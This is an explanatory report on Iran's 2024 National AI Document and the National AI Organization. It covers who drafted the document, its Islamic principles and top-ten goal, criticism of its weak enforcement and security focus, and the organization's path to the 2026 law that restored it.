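# Iran's National AI Document of 2024 and the National AI Organization

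## Who makes AI policy in Iran, and how the document was drafted

The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, the state body that sets policy for culture, education and science, adopted Iran's National AI Document in the summer of 2024. The document grounds AI policy in Islamic values and aims to place Iran among the ten leading AI countries by the Solar Hijri (Iranian calendar) year 1412, which begins in March 2033. In the weeks around the document's adoption, the council also created a National AI Organization under the president to coordinate the work. The next government set the organization aside in 2025, and parliament restored it by a law that went to the president in September 2026.

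Several institutions with overlapping powers helped produce the document. Parliament was not involved, and its absence explains much of what happened afterwards.

### The institutions

The supreme leader holds the highest office of state. He sets the country's general policies, commands the armed forces and appoints the head of the judiciary. Ali Khamenei held the office from 1989 until an airstrike killed him on 28 February 2026. His son Mojtaba became leader a week later. Hafezi and McDowall reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026) that Mojtaba had still not appeared in public by July. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures has led decision-making since the killing. The AI document was drafted entirely under the elder Khamenei, when a brief statement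 from him could prompt a dozen agencies to act.

Voters elect the president, who heads the cabinet and signs laws. Two parts of his government matter here. The Vice Presidency for Science, Technology and Knowledge-Based Economy (the Vice Presidency for Science), an office within the presidency, supports research and high-technology companies. The president appoints its head without a vote in parliament. The communications ministry is responsible for telecommunications and digital infrastructure. Parliament must approve its minister and can later vote the minister out.

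Parliament passes laws and the annual budget. Its bills take effect only after the Guardian Council, a panel of six clerics and six lawyers, finds them compatible with Islam and the constitution. The leader appoints the clerics.

The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution is outside this arrangement. Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, gave it its present form in 1984, and the constitution has no article on it. The president chairs it, the heads of parliament and the judiciary are members, and the supreme leader appoints many of the others. *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, describes it as a policy body that answers only to the supreme leader. A smaller auxiliary council (Shora-ye Mo'in) makes decisions that the full council delegates to it.

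### A resolution is not a law

Once the members of the Supreme Council pass a resolution, the Council sends it to the agencies concerned without a vote of parliament or a review by the Guardian Council. Khomeini told officials to carry out the Council's decisions, and they have generally treated them as binding, though people dispute how these decisions rank against acts of parliament. Parliament's research centre includes the National AI Document in its online collection of laws, although parliament never voted on it.

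The practical difference is money, because public spending needs parliament's budget act. Behrouz Minaei, a university teacher who helped draft the document, conceded this at a meeting in Qom in December 2024, which the quarterly *Rahavard-e Noor* wrote up as *بررسی سند توسعه هوش مصنوعی* ("A Review of the AI Development Document"). He said a document gets a budget when it gains legal standing, so the first task was to turn this one into law. He cited a former head of the Supreme Council as saying that the state could write thousands of documents and none would be useful without funds.

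Two clerics at the same meeting pressed him on enforcement. Mostafa Tabatabaei, who manages a digital library group at the host institute, asked who would supervise the document and who could compel anyone to follow it. He cited the national internet project as a precedent. Ministers had argued for years over who was responsible for it, until parliament and the Supreme Council of Cyberspace (a separate body for internet policy) assigned it to the communications ministry. Even then, he said, nobody could make the ministry do the work. He also recalled anti-corruption software that the state had built for municipalities, which by his account only three or four nationwide agreed to use. His colleague Ahmad Shojaeifar compared the European Union's AI law, which has more than a hundred articles, with the Iranian text, which he found short and mostly general.

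Minaei accepted much of this. He answered that some of the objections were to the constitution and its separation of powers, and that an imperfect document was still worth having, just as a house with defects is still a house. This is a fair defence of writing the document, but it doesn't answer Tabatabaei's question. The national internet example complicates both men's arguments, because the ministry still stalled after parliament intervened. Legal standing may have been necessary for a budget but not enough to make agencies cooperate.

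### Khamenei's call and the early drafts

The top-ten goal goes back to a speech that Khamenei gave to young academic high achievers on 17 November 2021. In the English report that the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution (2021) published the next day, he calls AI an essential issue with a role in managing the world's future, and says Iran must act to be among the top ten countries in it. The remark takes up a few lines of a long address about emigration, import policy and technology companies. The report gives no deadline for the goal, though officials supplied deadlines later, and it does not specify whether "top ten" refers to publications, computing power, revenue or some published index.

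Khamenei set out three steps for Iranian science: close the gap with the leading countries, go beyond the existing frontier, and then build a "new Islamic civilization" on the results. The phrase is the official term for a modern society built on Islamic thought, and building such a society became the stated purpose of the 2024 document.

Work on an AI strategy had already begun by then. Minaei dated its start to 1398 (2019–20), when a working group in the Vice Presidency for Science took up AI, the internet of things and blockchain. The group first read documents from other governments, including those of China, Finland, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Ireland and Canada, and compared them under eight headings, among them research, training, technology transfer, regulation and data. It had a first draft after about two years, so the draft predated Khamenei's speech or dated from about the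 same time, and the top-ten goal must have entered the text afterwards.

A second text, a national roadmap, is the one that has caused most confusion. It apparently came from the ICT Research Institute, the research arm of the communications ministry, in the autumn of 2021. Recorded Future places its preparation after Khamenei's speech and describes it in some detail. Its drafters reviewed the strategies of 23 countries and produced 14 "macro policies", 47 "micro-policies", 39 general actions and 155 projects. They set these targets:

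- AI in use in 45 percent of industry
- $8 billion of investment in AI
- a 12 percent share of GDP for AI
- 80 percent of research directed at the country's needs
- 600,000 trained specialists by the year 1410, which begins in March 2031

The first three figures and the year 1410 come from the roadmap, though commentators often credit them to the National AI Document of 2024. None of them appears in the 2024 document's vision statement or seven broad goals. The 2024 document's horizon is 1412, and the Supreme Council set its indicators for five years, which would end well before 1410. Minaei mentioned a horizon of 1407 for an earlier stage of his own group's draft. The three different end dates suggest that at least two teams were working separately, each with its own timeline.

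### Rival drafts

More drafts followed. In September 2022 the Supreme Council set up an AI commission, which according to Recorded Future included officials from the armed forces, the leader's office, the intelligence ministry and the higher education ministry. In December 2023 the daily newspaper Farhikhtegan published *توسعه هوش مصنوعی از مسیر هم افزایی می گذرد* ("AI development runs through synergy"), which tried to sort out who was responsible for the document. According to the article, the Supreme Council had been among the first to take up AI, and its sole task was to write the document. Then, during work on the country's seventh development plan, the government and parliament gave the same task to the communications ministry and the Supreme Council of Cyberspace. The Vice Presidency for Science had the task too. It had opened a headquarters for AI and robotics that summer and had spoken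 of six technology hubs and a national AI laboratory, but the newspaper could find no further news of the hubs or the laboratory.

Institutions were still competing to draft the document in June 2024. Mohammad Reza Hasani Ahangar, president of Imam Hussein University in Tehran and a member of the government's AI steering body, told the state-owned Iran Daily that the communications ministry and the National Center for Cyberspace had one draft, the Supreme Council had another, and the government's new AI centre was working on a third (*Iran targets top five global AI ranking*, 2024). (Despite the headline, he spoke of the top ten.) He thought the country had plenty of strategic maps and documents but lacked a division of labour among its institutions.

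In Minaei's tidier account, the Vice Presidency's draft went out to the seminary and many universities, came back with additions, and then went to the Supreme Council, whose staff asked the drafters to recast it in the Council's format. He said much of the final wording comes from that format. The seminary wrote the value principles, none of which were in the first draft. Hasani Ahangar came with people from the General Staff of the Armed Forces and insisted on material about defence, security and policing. The drafters had left it out because they knew the military had its own secret AI document, but they added it. Someone also moved the document's horizon from 1407 to 1412 so that it would not be tied to a single government.

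Minaei was describing his own work, and no second account confirms who inserted which passage. The finished text fits his account, since it has a full article of Islamic principles, lists defence and policing among the priority fields, and sets 1412 as its horizon. His remark about the universities is harder to reconcile with Farhikhtegan, which complained that academics had played hardly any part in drafting AI documents and that the participants all came from state bodies. They may both be right, since a university can receive a draft for comment without having much say in it.

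### From Raisi's order to the final text

On 7 November 2023, the Supreme Council tried to end the contest with a one-article resolution on "finalizing and adopting" a National AI Document. On 3 December, President Ebrahim Raisi ordered the Vice Presidency for Science to set up a national steering committee and a national AI centre. The president or his vice president for science was to chair the committee, with the head of the AI centre as its secretary. The other members were to be the budget and civil service chiefs, six ministers (industry, science, health, communications, economy and defence), the secretary of the Supreme Council, the head of a state innovation fund, and two presidential appointees.

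In *Iran forms AI Strategic Council*, a notice from CISTC, a government body for international scientific cooperation, Rouhollah Dehghani Firouzabadi, then vice president for science, said the committee would pool the country's AI resources. The centre would build shared computing and data services and run large projects. Iran was to become one of the top ten countries in AI within a decade, a wish Khamenei had earlier expressed without setting a date.

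Raisi died in a helicopter crash in May 2024, and First Vice President Mohammad Mokhber served as acting president until a successor was elected. Work on AI policy continued, and Minaei credited Raisi with its momentum, doubting that the document would have passed so soon without him.

Adoption then came in two steps, which news reports treated as one. On 18 June 2024 (29 Khordad 1403), in its session 901, the full Supreme Council resolved to form a National AI Steering Council, establish the National AI Organization, and delegate the text of the National AI Document to the auxiliary council. The auxiliary council passed that text in its own session 483, some time in the following month. Both steps appear in the preamble of the official Persian text, the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution's *سند ملی هوش مصنوعی جمهوری اسلامی ایران* (2024). The line under the title names only session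 901, which helps explain why people date the whole document to June.

Some reports, including EghtesadOnline's *Iran approves general articles of AI Document* (2024), date the meeting to Wednesday 19 June instead of Tuesday 18 June. EghtesadOnline published its short item that Wednesday morning, but the official text gives the date as Tuesday 29 Khordad and is the better authority. Although the item's headline refers to the AI document, its first sentence reports that the Council approved the "general articles" of a different document, the one founding the organization and its council. This agrees with the official preamble and with Hasani Ahangar, who still spoke of Iran's comprehensive AI document as yet to be written in an interview published five days after session 901.

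Recorded Future adds that the June approval involved a review of the organization's statutes and 18,000 supporting documents to make sure the project was not "tainted by Western influence". The figure of 18,000 is hard to believe without a second source. The aim is also odd, because Minaei's group had started from a collection of foreign strategies and said so openly.

Mokhber issued the document for implementation on 20 July 2024 (30 Tir 1403). It went to the cabinet, the General Staff of the Armed Forces, eight ministries, the management of the seminaries, the National Center for Cyberspace and several other bodies. At the Qom meeting, Tabatabaei mistook this distribution list for a list of the document's drafters. It cannot be a list of drafters, because it includes the National AI Organization, which the Supreme Council had created only a month before. Masoud Pezeshkian had already won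 the presidential election by 20 July. He took office at the end of the month, and his government, which had not written the document, became responsible for carrying it out.

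## What the document says about Islamic values and national goals

The document Mokhber issued in July 2024 opens with a list of recipients and a long preamble, followed by articles on definitions, values, and the country's vision and goals. The seminary, the military and science officials all worked on the drafts, and their respective concerns with theology, security and catching up with foreign rivals often appear in the same sentence. The document rarely says which should take priority.

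The recipients show how widely the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution expected the policy to reach. They include the armed forces' General Staff, the seminaries that train Shia clerics, and the defence, intelligence and culture ministries. Oddly, the list omits the judiciary, which runs some of the state's most ambitious AI projects, and doesn't name the education ministry or the state budget organization. The last two belong to the executive, so the copies for the presidency and the cabinet may have been meant to cover them.

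### The preamble

The preamble's first sentence names monotheism, justice and comprehensive security as chief marks of the new Islamic civilization, and says these should set the direction of new technologies. The document presents AI as a means of reaching that civilization. It describes AI as working in some ways like human intelligence and as changing how people live under "smart" Islamic governance. The Persian word for smart, *hushmand*, shares its root with the term for AI, so the phrase suggests both wise government and government by computer.

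The document describes AI as a social phenomenon bound up with a society's religious and cultural life, so every dimension of it should rest on the Islamic Republic's values and on its own people and capabilities. On a strict reading, the data and the model would have to meet this standard too, so screening a finished product for offensive output would not be enough. This helps explain why the document's later goals include home-grown models.

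The rest of the document resembles many other national strategies. It compares AI with oil, electricity and information technology, and calls for private business, technology transfer and suitable regulation. It says Iran is already among the leading countries in AI research papers, but gives no figure. The priority fields include health, farming, energy, policing, the media, and "Iranian culture and Islamic civilization".

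### How Article 1 defines AI and its ethics

Article 1 defines eight terms. It describes AI as a machine's ability to carry out automated, systematic functions, such as learning, inference, prediction, decision-making and action, by using knowledge and processing data. This is broad enough to cover both a credit-scoring program and a chatbot. The definition also includes AI's consequences, including its effects on human relationships and the environment. It adds that AI is by nature data-based, networked, algorithmic, clustered, layered and integrated, and rests on classical and newer logics, a description that seems to have little legal use. The article does not define companies that supply AI systems or high-risk uses, and a regulator would need both definitions.

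The definition of AI ethics is more revealing. It describes a set of moral principles for developing and using AI responsibly, on the basis of Islamic values, and gives twelve examples of ethical issues:

- privacy
- individual and social rights
- the security of society
- fairness
- explainability
- transparency
- freedom from discrimination and bias
- accountability
- alignment with the values and norms of Islamic society
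- responsibility
- trust
- preventing misuse

Most of the twelve considerations would look familiar in a European or Singaporean ethics code. The Islamic one is listed ninth, and nothing marks it as more important than the others. But the definition also begins and ends with Islamic values, since its stated purpose is to increase AI's benefits and reduce its harms on the basis of Islamic belief. Islamic norms are therefore both one of the twelve considerations and the basis for judging the other eleven.

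Article 1 has no rule for choosing between these items when they conflict, so the result depends on who has the authority to interpret it. If the police wanted cameras to identify women who break the compulsory dress code, for example, the cameras would do badly on privacy but well on alignment with official norms. An official could defend them by citing the Islamic framing of the whole definition, and a cleric could cite the same framing to oppose them, because the Quran forbids believers to spy on one another.

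### The eleven principles of Article 2

Article 2 ties the document to the constitution, to Khamenei's 2019 manifesto on the "second step" of the revolution, and to the country's older science plan. It then lists eleven principles, some religious, some about national power, and some that would be acceptable almost anywhere.

| No. | Principle, in brief | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow Islamic belief and morals, strengthen the Islamic way of life, avoid corruption, wrongdoing and heedlessness | Religious |
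| 2 | Take account of human nature as Islamic philosophy and teaching describe it | Religious |
| 3 | Use AI to further the ideals of the "divine human" and Islamic society | Religious |
| 4 | Idealism, self-reliance, self-belief, growth from within combined with an outward look | National |
| 5 | Justice, dignity, rights, and physical, spiritual and mental health | Widely shared |
| 6 | Preserve national independence, security, interests and authority | National |
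| 7 | Build an AI sector that empowers and informs people, respects ethics and creates civilization | Mixed |
| 8 | Respect privacy and protect data | Widely shared |
| 9 | Deal shrewdly with the great powers in order to break monopolies | National |
| 10 | Prevent the misuse of AI for the domination of people by other people or by AI | Widely shared |
| 11 | Strengthen natural human relationships and avoid social isolation | Widely shared |

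The first principle has the widest reach because it covers heedlessness (*gheflat*), a term from Islamic ethics for forgetting God, usually through distraction. A ban on AI that encourages corruption would cover software for making pornography, while a ban on encouraging heedlessness could extend to an entertainment app simply because people spend all evening on it. The document gives no test for either corruption or heedlessness.

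The national principles stop short of calling for isolation. The phrase "growth from within combined with an outward look" comes from the "resistance economy", Khamenei's doctrine for living with sanctions. Under it, Iran should produce what it can at home and still trade abroad. The ninth principle presents the great powers as monopolists to handle cleverly, but it doesn't tell Iranian firms to avoid their technology.

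The tenth principle addresses both the domination of people by AI and the domination of people by other people. The first worry is common in AI ethics worldwide, while the second is more political, and Iranian officials usually apply it to foreign powers. *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV, coupled one such warning with concern about AI in warfare. But the principle is not limited to foreign powers, so read literally it also covers an Iranian agency that uses AI to control Iranians.

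### The vision and the seven goals

The vision in Article 3 is for Iran to be among the world's ten leading AI countries by the Iranian year 1412 (March 2033 to March 2034). Some accounts give 2032, which is too early. The vision does not define "leading". It says Iran will rely on Islamic values, national capabilities and "smart" use of global ties, with the aim of establishing the new Islamic civilization. It also promises that Iran will use AI to make the greatest progress in government, wealth, health, welfare and security.

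The seven goals are:

1. to train enough specialist, skilled and committed people for a top-ten country
2. to build legal, data and computing infrastructure, along with home-grown large multimodal models (systems that handle images or sound as well as text)
3. to become the AI research hub of Southwest Asia, and an international authority in at least one branch of the field
4. to raise innovation in agriculture, industry and services
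5. to make the economy more competitive at home and abroad
6. to take an active part in international cooperation, with priority for aligned countries
7. to improve the quality of government, with emphasis on social justice, national security, stability, cohesion and social capital

In official Iranian usage, the word "committed" in the first goal usually implies loyalty to the revolution. The second goal depends partly on the National Information Network, the national internet project whose delays Tabatabaei complained about in Qom. The third goal is much more modest than the vision, because a country can be an authority in one branch of AI, such as Persian speech recognition, and remain far from the top ten overall.

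The sixth goal is in tension with the promise to break the monopolies of great powers, because Iran's aligned partners include China and Russia. Filterwatch's *Control Over Innovation*, an analysis by a project that monitors internet censorship in Iran, notes that the country's 25-year cooperation programme with China mentions AI and that Iran has signed similar agreements with Russia. It also reports experts' fears that Iran would import surveillance methods along with the equipment. Relying on Chinese suppliers would reduce American control of the technology but would do little for the self-reliance described in the fourth principle.

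### Indicators without numbers

A heading for evaluation indicators follows the goals. Under it, the document says that its target values cover five years, despite its ten-year horizon, because the field changes so fast. The print version on the website of parliament's research centre ends with that sentence, where the table should begin. Neither the table nor any later articles on strategies, actions or duties have been found.

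Other writers attribute provisions to the document that may belong to this missing part. Filterwatch mentions a target of "50,000 person-courses" for training employees and an emphasis on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under simplified rules. Neither is in the first three articles, so they could come from later ones or from the separate 23-page development programme that Filterwatch also describes.

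The top-ten goal is much harder to assess without the missing table. If the Council chose a measure of "leading", it would have put it in that table. A government can make progress on published papers while falling behind on computing power, and the vision statement alone is not enough to determine which of them counts.

### Who would enforce the values

*Value Based Artificial Intelligence Governance Model in Iran* (2026) examines the gap between the document's principles and the means of carrying them out. Zarifian Yeganeh, who teaches management at the University of Tehran, analysed policy documents and interviewed nine experts, drawing on value-sensitive design, in which engineers build human values into a technology as they design it. Zarifian Yeganeh identified three main problems: Iran has no independent body to govern AI, too many institutions do overlapping work, and AI models are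 complex and opaque.

The study started from the gap, so it is not independent proof that the gap exists, and nine interviews are few. But its first two problems match what Farhikhtegan and the clerics in Qom had described before, from quite different positions. Zarifian Yeganeh's remedy has three layers. A strategic layer would hold core values such as human dignity, an operational layer would turn them into flexible rules made with public participation, and a supervisory layer would check transparency and responsibility. One concrete proposal is to require ethical clearance for every AI project before it starts. That would give the principles some force, provided the body granting clearance could refuse a ministry or the police. This is the hardest part of the plan because, as the study itself notes, there is no independent body.

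*AI on the Legal Balance* (2026), by the legal scholar Reza Farajpour and the philosopher David Gunkel, applies a stricter test to the European Union, the United States, China, Canada and Iran. It compares them on eleven indicators, including privacy, transparency, liability and independent supervision. For each indicator, Farajpour and Gunkel asked whether an explicit rule existed, whether it was in force, and whether it came with penalties and a named enforcer. They rated a country "strong" if it met all three conditions and "weak" if it met only one or had only non-binding documents. They did the scoring themselves, and no second team checked it. They concluded that in July 2026 Iran still had no comprehensive binding AI law and no definite supervisory structure. Parliament's AI law went to the president two months later.

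The document's eighth principle explicitly supports privacy. Whether it is in force depends on the unresolved argument over the rank of Supreme Council resolutions. The first three articles set no penalty for violating it, name no enforcer and give citizens no way to complain. Similarly, the document lists explainability as an ethical issue but gives nobody a right to an explanation.

The Supreme Council wrote principles and left the rules to others. Religion or ideology alone doesn't explain this weakness, because a state that wants AI to conform to an official doctrine can still write enforceable rules. Farajpour and Gunkel describe China's approach as ideological too, yet Chinese rules require companies that offer generative AI to filter content and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration.

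### Is security the real purpose?

Filterwatch argues that national security has become the real driver of Iranian AI policy. It notes that the National AI Document links better government with national security, and says this approach treats privacy and free expression as potential obstacles instead of protected values.

The text supports only part of Filterwatch's argument. The seventh goal includes national security alongside social justice and social capital, but most of the other goals concern training, research and the economy. The document also includes privacy in its definition of ethics and lists it as a separate principle. Filterwatch has a better case on free expression, which none of the three articles mentions. Security also recurs throughout, from the first sentence of the preamble to the vision, though its meaning shifts between protecting data, keeping the public safe and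 preserving the state's authority. An agency could use this vagueness to justify surveillance, but the vagueness doesn't show that surveillance was the drafters' main purpose.

Filterwatch's stronger evidence comes from what the state does with AI, especially in the courts. A separate judicial reform document calls for automated case reviews and less human involvement in referring questions to experts. The judiciary is also building Tenad, a system that draws on more than 110 million past rulings to help judges find conflicting decisions. Tenad could repeat old biases in automated form, but Filterwatch goes too far in saying this is guaranteed, because a judge can disregard a search tool. The risk grows if software helps decide which rulings count as "strong", a measure the Supreme Court uses to evaluate lower courts, because judges might then copy whatever pattern scored well.

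The document's Islamic principles, if taken seriously, could limit automation in the courts. Filterwatch points out that Article 167 of the constitution requires judges to consult Islamic sources and valid fatwas when no law covers a case, a task that calls for human reasoning.

The same analysis warns that the authorities could use data from ordinary services to track protesters. Iran is developing AI assistants for government offices and for the Arbaeen pilgrimage to Karbala in Iraq, and people may share data with them for convenience. Filterwatch also cites Recorded Future's warning that Iran is probably increasing its efforts to use AI to enforce moral codes and monitor dissent. These are forecasts, but the privacy principle offers little protection if they prove right.

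### Two supreme leaders on AI

Ali Khamenei emphasised independence when he spoke about AI in 2024. On 27 August, five weeks after the document went out, he received Pezeshkian and his ministers for the first time, as Iran News' *Leader Urges Iran’s Breakthrough in AI Technologies* reported. According to *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024), a translation by MEMRI, a media-monitoring institute in Washington, he told them that Iran's military and civilian agencies already used AI, but that "being end-users is not an advantage". He said that others controlled the technology's deep layers and, if Iran failed to master those layers, might set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Iran would then have to ask permission for some uses of AI and be refused others.

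The argument conflates dependence on foreign suppliers with dependence on international regulators. Building its own models makes a country safer from a supplier that cuts off access, but not necessarily from a regulator. Iran's mastery of uranium enrichment brought it more attention from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Khamenei's defenders could reply that inspectors cannot take away knowledge a country already has, so it makes sense to acquire that knowledge before any rules take effect.

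Faiz Afra (2025) also made the comparison in an academic article, *Review of the Islamic Republic of Iran's strategies for developing artificial intelligence*, predicting that AI would soon matter to national independence much as nuclear energy does. The article grouped Khamenei's statements from January 2019 to August 2024 by theme and derived policies from them, including preventive measures against reliance on foreign technology. It placed his remark that Iran should reach at least the top ten under the theme of AI as a key element in national development. Faiz Afra deliberately left out what Iranian agencies were doing, so the article is better evidence of how a leader's remarks become doctrine than of whether the doctrine works.

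By the autumn of 2026 Iran had been through a war in which its leader was killed and the United States used AI in its attacks. In October The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026) reported that the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had made this call. It also said that Iran's push to put AI into its defence systems had sped up after its confrontation with Israel in 2024. The call may have been part of a message to the police that state media carried the day before. According to Press TV's *Leader hails Iran’s police for standing firm against enemy’s malicious blows* (2026), Khamenei praised the police for their role in keeping order during the recent wars.

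The younger Khamenei's call lends weight to Filterwatch's view of where policy is heading, though a wartime appeal is weak evidence of what the drafters intended two years earlier. The document does leave room for what he urged, since its preamble lists defence, security and policing among the priority fields and its sixth principle protects national security and authority. An official who objected on privacy grounds could cite the eighth principle, but the three articles name no one who must consider the objection.

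## The National AI Organization from its founding to the 2026 law

The National AI Organization was responsible for carrying out the document. No confirmed name of a head or acting head has been found for any period of its history.

### The founding resolution and the launch

The National AI Organization's first legal basis was the June 2024 single-article resolution of the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution. The National AI Steering Council was to direct policy, and the organization was to carry it out. The Supreme Council also defined "organization" in the National AI Document as the National AI Organization.

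A later part of the document sets out the organization's duties. The best account of them comes from Saeed Reza Ameli, a communications professor who led the commission that finalized the text. In an interview that Farhikhtegan (2024) published on 2 July, he said the document had seven articles, the last of them about the organization. It also had seven national strategies and nearly 50 action programmes, which the organization would carry out. He said the organization's head would rank as a vice president and sit in the cabinet because it was a national body.

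That rank would have made the head equal to the vice president for science, whose office had done much of the government's AI work until then, and would have given the two officials many grounds for conflict.

Ameli was confident that the document would not be ignored. He said that the president personally guaranteed its execution, and that other bodies created by the Supreme Council, including the Vice Presidency for Science and the National Elites Foundation, had easily obtained money and staff. These bodies are a better precedent than the critics in Qom acknowledged, but the precedent depends on a president who wants the new body to exist. Pezeshkian won the presidential election three days after the interview appeared.

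Mokhber inaugurated the organization anyway on 9 July 2024, eleven days before he issued the document it was meant to carry out. According to Iran Daily's *Iran launches National AI Organization*, the organization was to implement a national AI strategy that Raisi had first proposed in December 2023. It would operate under the presidency, with a reported budget of around $5 billion, and work closely with private companies. The communications ministry would help it prepare data. Mokhber also promised computing infrastructure, with support from the National Development Fund, which saves part of Iran's oil income.

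Dehghani Firouzabadi, still vice president for science, attended the ceremony, according to TV BRICS's *Iran opens national artificial intelligence organisation* (2024), published the next day. The article's text says an AI organization "will be established", which was more accurate than the headline. The organization still had no charter several months later, and neither report of the launch names a head.

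### A charter, then a headquarters

People were already arguing about what the organization should do. Mohammad Hadi Bekaei, who ran the AI centre at the communications ministry's ICT Research Institute, told Farhikhtegan that it should regulate, distribute money and improve relations between agencies, but stay out of executive work. His main reason was that if Iran concentrated its resources in one body, foreign governments could sanction that body just as it matured, and specialists would then hesitate to work with it. If the organization instead spread the money among companies and universities, he argued, some of their managers would fail but others would succeed. Bekaei conceded that this would scatter effort and duplicate some work, but he thought the benefits were greater.

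He had an interest in the outcome, because his institute was developing computing infrastructure, technical standards and a laboratory for testing AI products, and was working on an AI bill for the government. A powerful central organization could have taken over much of this work. The sanctions argument is still serious, although a sanctioned body that gives out grants can also cause trouble for recipients. Bekaei wanted the organization to support the field as the Vice Presidency for Science did, but if the two bodies were to do the same job, it was unclear why Iran needed both.

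Hossein Afshin, Pezeshkian's vice president for science, at first described a similar role for the organization. He said it would plan and oversee AI activities without intervening directly, according to CISTC's *Iran vice president for science says cabinet drafting charter*, an undated notice from before May 2025. The cabinet was drafting a charter to set out the organization's duties and structure. Afshin also promised to keep state-owned companies out of markets where private technology firms were succeeding. At this point the government still accepted, at least formally, that the organization would exist.

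On 13 May 2025 the government approved the AI Headquarters under Afshin's office instead. Filterwatch says the decision effectively shelved the organization. No government order abolishing the organization has surfaced, so the Supreme Council's resolution apparently remained formally in force while the cabinet stopped acting on it.

The headquarters was a much smaller body. The Vice Presidency for Science already had eight units that each promoted a field of technology, and it was adding one for AI and one for cybersecurity, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* (2025). Abdolhasan Bahrami, who directed the centre that steers these units, said on 25 May that the two new ones would begin work once the president issued a directive and Afshin introduced them. The AI Headquarters therefore had government approval, but Bahrami named nobody to lead it. Its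 head would report to Afshin, whereas Ameli had expected the organization's head to sit beside him in cabinet.

Most of the government's case comes from Afshin's remarks, though he did not offer them as a defence of the May decision. In CISTC's *Vice President*, another undated notice, he said his office was the main authority for drafting and approving AI strategies and sent its policies through the relevant legal channels. He also said that producing "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, was a matter for the market and not a direct function of government. On this view, a separate organization had little left to do, because the Vice Presidency for Science already wrote the policy and the state was supposed to leave production to companies.

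Ameli had argued the opposite before the launch. He said that AI would affect industry, agriculture and services, and that many countries were setting up overarching bodies for it, such as the United Arab Emirates' AI ministry. An office responsible for science has no obvious authority over hospitals or farms, while a body of cabinet rank could at least take a dispute to the other ministers. Filterwatch attributes the changes to deep internal power struggles. That is plausible, but there was also a real disagreement about how much a central AI body should do.

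In practice the Vice Presidency for Science went beyond policy, planning and oversight by running an AI project. According to Farhikhtegan, it unveiled the first AI assistants for ministers in August 2025. Universities had built them, so Afshin could reasonably say that his office left the engineering to others. One assistant, Tusa, was for the energy ministry and answered questions in Persian or English by drawing on 800 laws and 10,000 documents. Afshin described a related tool, the Presidential AI Assistant, as open-source, state-owned software that would make government agencies early users of Iranian AI.

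It also had a 23-page development programme, which set out 15 lines of work to follow until the state settled the final governance structure. Filterwatch dates the programme to August 2024 and credits it to "the Headquarters", but the government did not approve the AI Headquarters until nine months later. The Vice Presidency's older headquarters for AI and robotics most likely wrote it.

### Parliament's bill

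Parliament approved the outline of a national AI bill four days after the government's decision, probably on 17 May 2025, the date Filterwatch gives. Farajpour and Gunkel give 16 May, but that was a Friday, Iran's weekly day of rest.

The vote was in effect a direct reply to the government, because the bill would revive the organization that the government had just set aside. But parliament can't have drafted a national AI bill in four days. Members must have had a draft before 13 May, and the government may even have approved its headquarters to act before parliament did.

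A vote on the outline approves a bill's purpose and leaves the wording for later. The bill then went to parliament's industries and mines committee, and members voted on its articles one at a time. They passed the article creating the National AI Steering Council, chaired by the president, on 15 October 2025 and the article on the organization on 26 October.

IMNA's *Iran Establishes Independent National Artificial Intelligence Organization Under Presidential Supervision*, a news agency report, says members approved an independent organization that day that would answer to the president, who would appoint its head. It would use existing national capacities and resources. Within three months of the law's enactment, the organization had to prepare its statute, a founding charter like the one the cabinet had been drafting under Afshin, and submit it to the cabinet for approval.

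The organization had to write this statute with the Vice Presidency for Science, the planning and civil service agencies and five ministries. This gave its rivals a good deal of influence. The Vice Presidency for Science, which had taken over the organization's work, would help decide what the organization was allowed to do, and the cabinet that had shelved the organization would have the final say. The procedure also depended on an early appointment, since the organization could not draft anything without a head or staff.

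### The law of September 2026

Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, sent the law to Pezeshkian to be implemented on 13 September 2026. The fullest account of the law is a short report by the Arabic-language state channel Al-Alam, *إيران تقر قانونا وطنيا لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) ("Iran Adopts a National Law to Develop AI"). The law has twelve articles and eight further clauses. Parliament passed it in open session based on a report from the industries and mines committee, and the Guardian Council then approved it. Al-Alam doesn't date the Guardian Council's approval, but it probably came in the summer, because Farajpour and Gunkel still described the bill as unfinished in July.

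Article 2 establishes the organization as an independent body to organize and develop the country's AI sector. It works under the president's supervision, must follow existing laws and regulations, and is to be formed from facilities, funds and staff that the state already has.

"Independent" here means separate from the ministries and the Vice Presidency for Science, but not from the government as a whole, as a court or an autonomous regulator would be. If the president's office misused an AI system, the organization would have to investigate the president, who supervises it.

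The limit on funds and staff probably stems from Article 75 of Iran's constitution, which bars members of parliament from proposing bills that raise public spending unless they also show how to cover the cost. The AI bill came from members rather than the cabinet, and members often get around the rule by promising to use existing resources. The organization's staff and money must therefore come from other agencies. The obvious source is the AI Headquarters, which has the most similar job, but Afshin's office would then lose staff and money to the body it had displaced. If no agency gives up resources, the organization will exist in law but have almost no staff or money.

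The other eleven articles are harder to describe because no complete text of the law has been found. One of them very likely covers the National AI Steering Council, since parliament passed such an article in October 2025 and Article 2 mentions the council's secretariat. Al-Alam reports that the law creates the organization "alongside" this secretariat, while IMNA had earlier described the new body as having its own secretariat under the president. The original text may well make the organization the council's secretariat, in which case the same officials would prepare and carry out the council's decisions.

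It is also unclear whether the three-month deadline for a statute survived. The article on the organization was Article 3 when members passed it in October 2025 and Article 2 in the final law, so parliament at least rearranged the bill afterwards. Al-Alam's summary does not mention a statute, a deadline or the appointment of a head. If the deadline did survive, three months from 13 September would end in mid-December 2026, or later if counted from when the law took effect, since Iranian laws normally take effect fifteen days after publication. The lack of a statute at the start of December would therefore not yet be a breach of the law.

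### Who does what

The law adds a layer to an already crowded system. In July 2024 Farhikhtegan counted 18 government bodies with a role in AI, plus eight other state institutions, including parliament and the judiciary. The table lists the main bodies' roles as officials and lawmakers have described them. Duties under the statute are taken from the October 2025 version of the bill.

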